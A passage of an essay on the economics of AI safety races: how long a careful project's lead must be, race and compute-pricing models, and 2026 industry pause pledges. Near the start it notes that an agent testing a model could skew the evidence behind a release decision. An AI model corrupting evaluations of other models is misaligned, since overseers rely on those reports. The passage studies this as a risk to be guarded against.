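The more serious objection is that the risk may be spread over many tasks that look harmless. Gooen accepts that this could happen in some cases, but he doesn't expect it to be a general problem if people make a decent effort, though he says he could be convinced otherwise. A reader asked how the "top" tasks were meant to be ranked, since companies already screen every request for dangerous content. Gooen replied that those filters mainly block openly hazardous questions, such as how to make a bomb, whereas he meant work where mistakes matter, such as managing a database for a nuclear weapons programme.

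Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to think alignment research is one of the difficult cases. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret an odd result and what to report. None of these decisions looks catastrophic, but the verdict on whether to release the model depends on thousands of them. Requiring a trusted agent to make the final decision wouldn't help much if the evidence it received was already wrong.

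Gooen's argument therefore suits a company whose AI mostly answers customers' questions better than it suits the project in Yudkowsky's proposition, which is building the AI. If a fifth of that project's work could affect whether the AI is safe, doing that fifth at twenty times the ordinary cost would raise the total cost by 380%. To keep the rise to 50%, the project could spend only three and a half times the ordinary amount on each of those tasks.

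## Can a careful project afford to take longer than its rivals?

A careful project can still finish first if its lead is longer than the delay its safety work causes. If safety work adds *D* months and the project starts *L* months ahead, it finishes *D* − *L* months after a rival that skips the work. If *D* is larger than *L*, the project can finish first only by shortening the delay, lengthening its lead or persuading the rival to slow down too.

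If the corner-cutting project takes three years, the 2017 proposition predicts that the careful one will take at least 18 months longer. Companies don't publish how far ahead they are, but Epoch AI, a research institute, combines over 50 benchmarks into one capability index and records how long each model holds first place. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days, and the median for the models that led between GPT-4 and June 2026 was about seven weeks. Epoch AI has also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

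| Gap | Length | Delay it covers on a three-year project | Longest corner-cutting project for which it covers a 50% delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time in first place after GPT-4 | 7 weeks | 4% | 14 weeks |
| o1's time in first place | 98 days | 9% | 6 months |
| Open models behind closed ones | 4 months | 11% | 8 months |
| GPT-4's time in first place | 352 days | 32% | 23 months |

Even GPT-4's lead was less than a year, so it would not have covered an 18-month delay. Yudkowsky considers a two-year lead adequate.

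These gaps are only rough measures of a project's lead. Epoch AI ranks individual models, so a company can replace its own model at the top. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 overtook it, but OpenAI held first place for at least 194 days in a row. Some models also took the lead by less than the margin of error. The dates are release dates, so a company that holds a model back for safety tests looks further behind than it is. A high average on benchmarks also doesn't necessarily mean a company is close to building the kind of AI in Yudkowsky's proposition.

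Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives similar figures. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months. The true leads could be several times longer than seven weeks and still be much shorter than 18 months.

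### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to study how much safety a team would give up to stay ahead. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

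Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the rival can win by choosing just under 0.5. Winning is then worth about 0.5 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The rival therefore cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. This stops when the leader's safety level falls to 0.6, because the rival would then get 0.3 whether it won or not. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

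The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 1 lowers safety to 0.3 and raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

We can use this rule to convert a lead in months into a risk of disaster. Suppose complete safety would take 18 months, and skipping any share of the precautions saves the same share of the time. A seven-week lead then equals 0.09 on the model's scale, and a four-month lead equals 0.22. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 91% for the shorter lead and 78% for the longer one. With an enmity of 0.5, it is 82% and 56%. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows how safety grows with time, and Yudkowsky's 18 months would give a better than one-in-four chance of success rather than complete safety.

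The number of teams and what they know also affect the chance of disaster. The next table gives the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, so a difference in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
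|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race closer. The average gap between the best two teams is 0.67 when there are two teams and 0.33 when there are five, so with more teams the leader can do less extra safety work without losing its lead.

Information is dangerous in this model because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would be worthwhile. A leader who knows that a rival is just behind will drop precautions to stay in front. Two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability can't tell whether dropping precautions would change who wins, and in this example the risk isn't worth taking.

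Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both patterns. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions, adding teams can make the race safer. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own.

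Among other simplifications, the model assumes a single winner and no second chance. This fits Yudkowsky's expectations better than those of people who think several projects could keep correcting their mistakes. If finishing second is good enough, a careful project can accept a much longer delay. The model also assumes that every team understands the risk. A team that wrongly believed its AI was safe would skip the precautions even if it had no rivals.

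### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Governments and cloud companies can influence a race through the price of computing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but can make its AI harder to keep safe. Safety work improves the developer's odds of avoiding a disaster.

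Three exponents describe these effects. Performance grows with the computing used for it raised to the power β. The odds of avoiding a disaster grow with the computing used for safety raised to the power α, and shrink with performance raised to the power θ. A high θ means a large safety tax. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing raises the chance of disaster if θ is greater than α/β and lowers it if θ is smaller.

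For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the threshold at 1. The price of computing falls, and every developer uses four times as much of it for performance and four times as much for safety, so performance doubles. If the odds of avoiding a disaster were 3 to 1 beforehand, the result depends on θ as follows.

| θ | New odds of avoiding a disaster | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
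| 0.5 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |

In the last row, developers devote four times as much computing to safety but end up less safe, because the difficulty of controlling the AI has grown faster than their safety work. In the full model, they would also change how they divide their computing, but the threshold stays the same.

A government that wants safer AI needs some idea of θ to know whether to make computing cheaper or more expensive, and nobody has a reliable estimate for advanced AI. θ could be low, or even negative, if only safe systems sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they performed well but crashed.

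A government could instead subsidise one developer. A large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster as small as one likes, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap computing on safety. A small subsidy can do harm, since it may push the others to cut corners to catch up. This can happen even when the subsidy goes to the more careful developer, if its rival drops more precautions than the careful developer adds. These results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so they aren't mathematically proven.

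*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the model's creators, warns that safety can be especially low when one developer has only a small advantage. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the advantage is usually small. The summary concludes that simply changing compute prices isn't especially promising, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. These discounts would give back some of the time or money that a careful project loses.

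### Promises to pause

Companies that promised to pause have faced the same problem. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to unilaterally stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. A company without a lead falls behind as soon as it pauses, so the change is consistent with the arithmetic above. But it removes the commitment in a close race, when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

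By September, leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the whole industry to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. He thought the strongest argument for continuing quickly was that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. On this view, a careful project that takes too long also delays those defences.

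Amodei published his own call to slow development the same month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Altman also wanted outside experts to be able to check the safety of companies' systems. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, also backed the call, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

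At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force. Auditors might help companies learn what their rivals are doing, but a company deciding whether to slow down couldn't count on the accord to make the others slow down too.

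On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and compliance, and is moving more than 100 other employees (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

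A six-week delay is only 4% of a three-year project, but it is nearly as long as the median model has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index. The research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the project may lose roughly as much progress in six weeks now as it would have in twelve weeks then. But smaller research projects are continuing during the delay, which will make up for some of the lost time.

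A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for the industry. The first was that there should be limits, which could rise over time, on how much smarter than people an AI can become. The second was that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said its September pause had come at "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

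Amodei wants Congress to make such standards mandatory. Companies would have to assess the risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. The law would also block the training or release of models that reached certain capability levels without matching safety improvements. Neither company had persuaded the government to adopt these rules by early December.

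### Will customers and employees reward safety?

A careful project may make up some of the time it spends on extra safety work. If customers prefer safer AI, the project can earn more money, hire more people and buy more computing. Amodei thinks something similar already happens with recruits. In his November essay, he says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this.

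Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic encourages rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety measures. If even the best company's precautions are far from enough, he doesn't think spreading them is worth the added speed.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the November delay was announced, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day's trading is weak evidence that investors will accept delays, because the announcement may not have caused the rise, and investors might react very differently to a delay of 18 months.

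### Accidents can cost time too

A project that skips precautions can lose the time it saved if something goes wrong. Suppose a set of precautions takes two weeks, and a project that skips them has a 25% chance of an accident that stops work for ten weeks. That project loses 2.5 weeks on average, so the precautions save time. The incidents of 2026 suggest that some basic precautions, such as monitoring risky tests, also save time on average.

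An 18-month delay is much harder to justify in this way. If a careless three-year project had a 50% chance of an accident that stopped it for three years, it would lose 18 months on average. But half the time it would have no accident and finish 18 months before the careful project. With three such projects and independent accidents, the chance that at least one had no accident and finished before the careful project would be 88%.

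If a careless company's AI accidentally caused serious damage, governments might stop its careful rivals as well. If the damage was irreversible, the time the careless company lost would not make up for it.

### Secrecy and shared standards

Secrecy can lengthen a lead by forcing rivals to make the same discoveries themselves, which is partly why Yudkowsky wants closed research. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams also take fewer risks when they know less about one another's capability, which is another reason for secrecy. OpenAI, by contrast, has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, because it thinks this could be the basis for shared capability thresholds.

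In the race model, publishing such figures would usually increase the danger. But the teams in that model can't make agreements. Real companies can, though they can hardly keep an agreement about capability thresholds without a way to tell who has reached them. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Companies could reduce this conflict between secrecy and trust by publishing what the agreement requires and keeping their methods secret.

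Shared safety standards preserve a lead because they slow everyone down. Suppose two companies would finish in 36 and 40 months if both skipped extra safety work. If only the first does the work and takes 50% longer, it finishes after 54 months, 14 months behind its rival. If both take 50% longer, they finish after 54 and 60 months, and the first company's lead grows from four months to six.

American law could impose such a standard on American companies but not on their Chinese competitors. Amodei estimates that the American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, so together they could complete at most twelve months of an 18-month delay before a Chinese developer that hadn't slowed down caught up. To complete the rest without being overtaken, they would need Chinese developers to accept a similar standard. Otherwise, they would need a way to make their own AI safe in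 less time.
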